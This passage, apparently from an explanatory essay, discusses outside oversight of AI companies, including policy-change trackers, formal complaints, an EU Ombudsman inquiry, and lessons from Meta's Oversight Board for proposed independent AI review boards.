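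Trackers help watchdogs notice smaller changes. The American group The Midas Project records when AI companies edit their safety policies, which makes it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly. Following European AI standards used to require access to committee meetings or scattered documents, according to an AI Standards Hub piece by the creator of a free tracker for them.

Formal complaints are more useful against governments than against AI companies, because public bodies usually have to reply, while a company that receives a complaint directly has no comparable duty to explain itself. In November 2026, the EU Ombudsman was also examining whether the Commission had properly handled a possible conflict of interest when it made Siemens's chairman an AI envoy, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*.

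### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and the company has to answer it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend similar boards for AI, with irrevocable funding and members whom the company can't dismiss without cause. The boards would judge specific decisions against standards the company can't change at its convenience, and publish their reasons.

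Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of these criteria. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on the company's board, but Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it.

The Oversight Board has issued over 200 decisions, and Meta must obey its rulings on whether a post stays up. The Board has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta can refuse. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part. That figure is respectable, but it counts minor and major changes equally, and Meta may have refused the recommendations that mattered most.

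In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

Critics also point to the Board's narrow remit. The Board can hear only a tiny fraction of users' appeals, which numbered more than a million in 2022. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but it had no power to block the changes.

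An AI board with the same powers might be able to reinstate a banned user but only advise on whether to release a dangerous model. Its binding powers would need to cover releases and risky training runs. It would also have to decide sooner, because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
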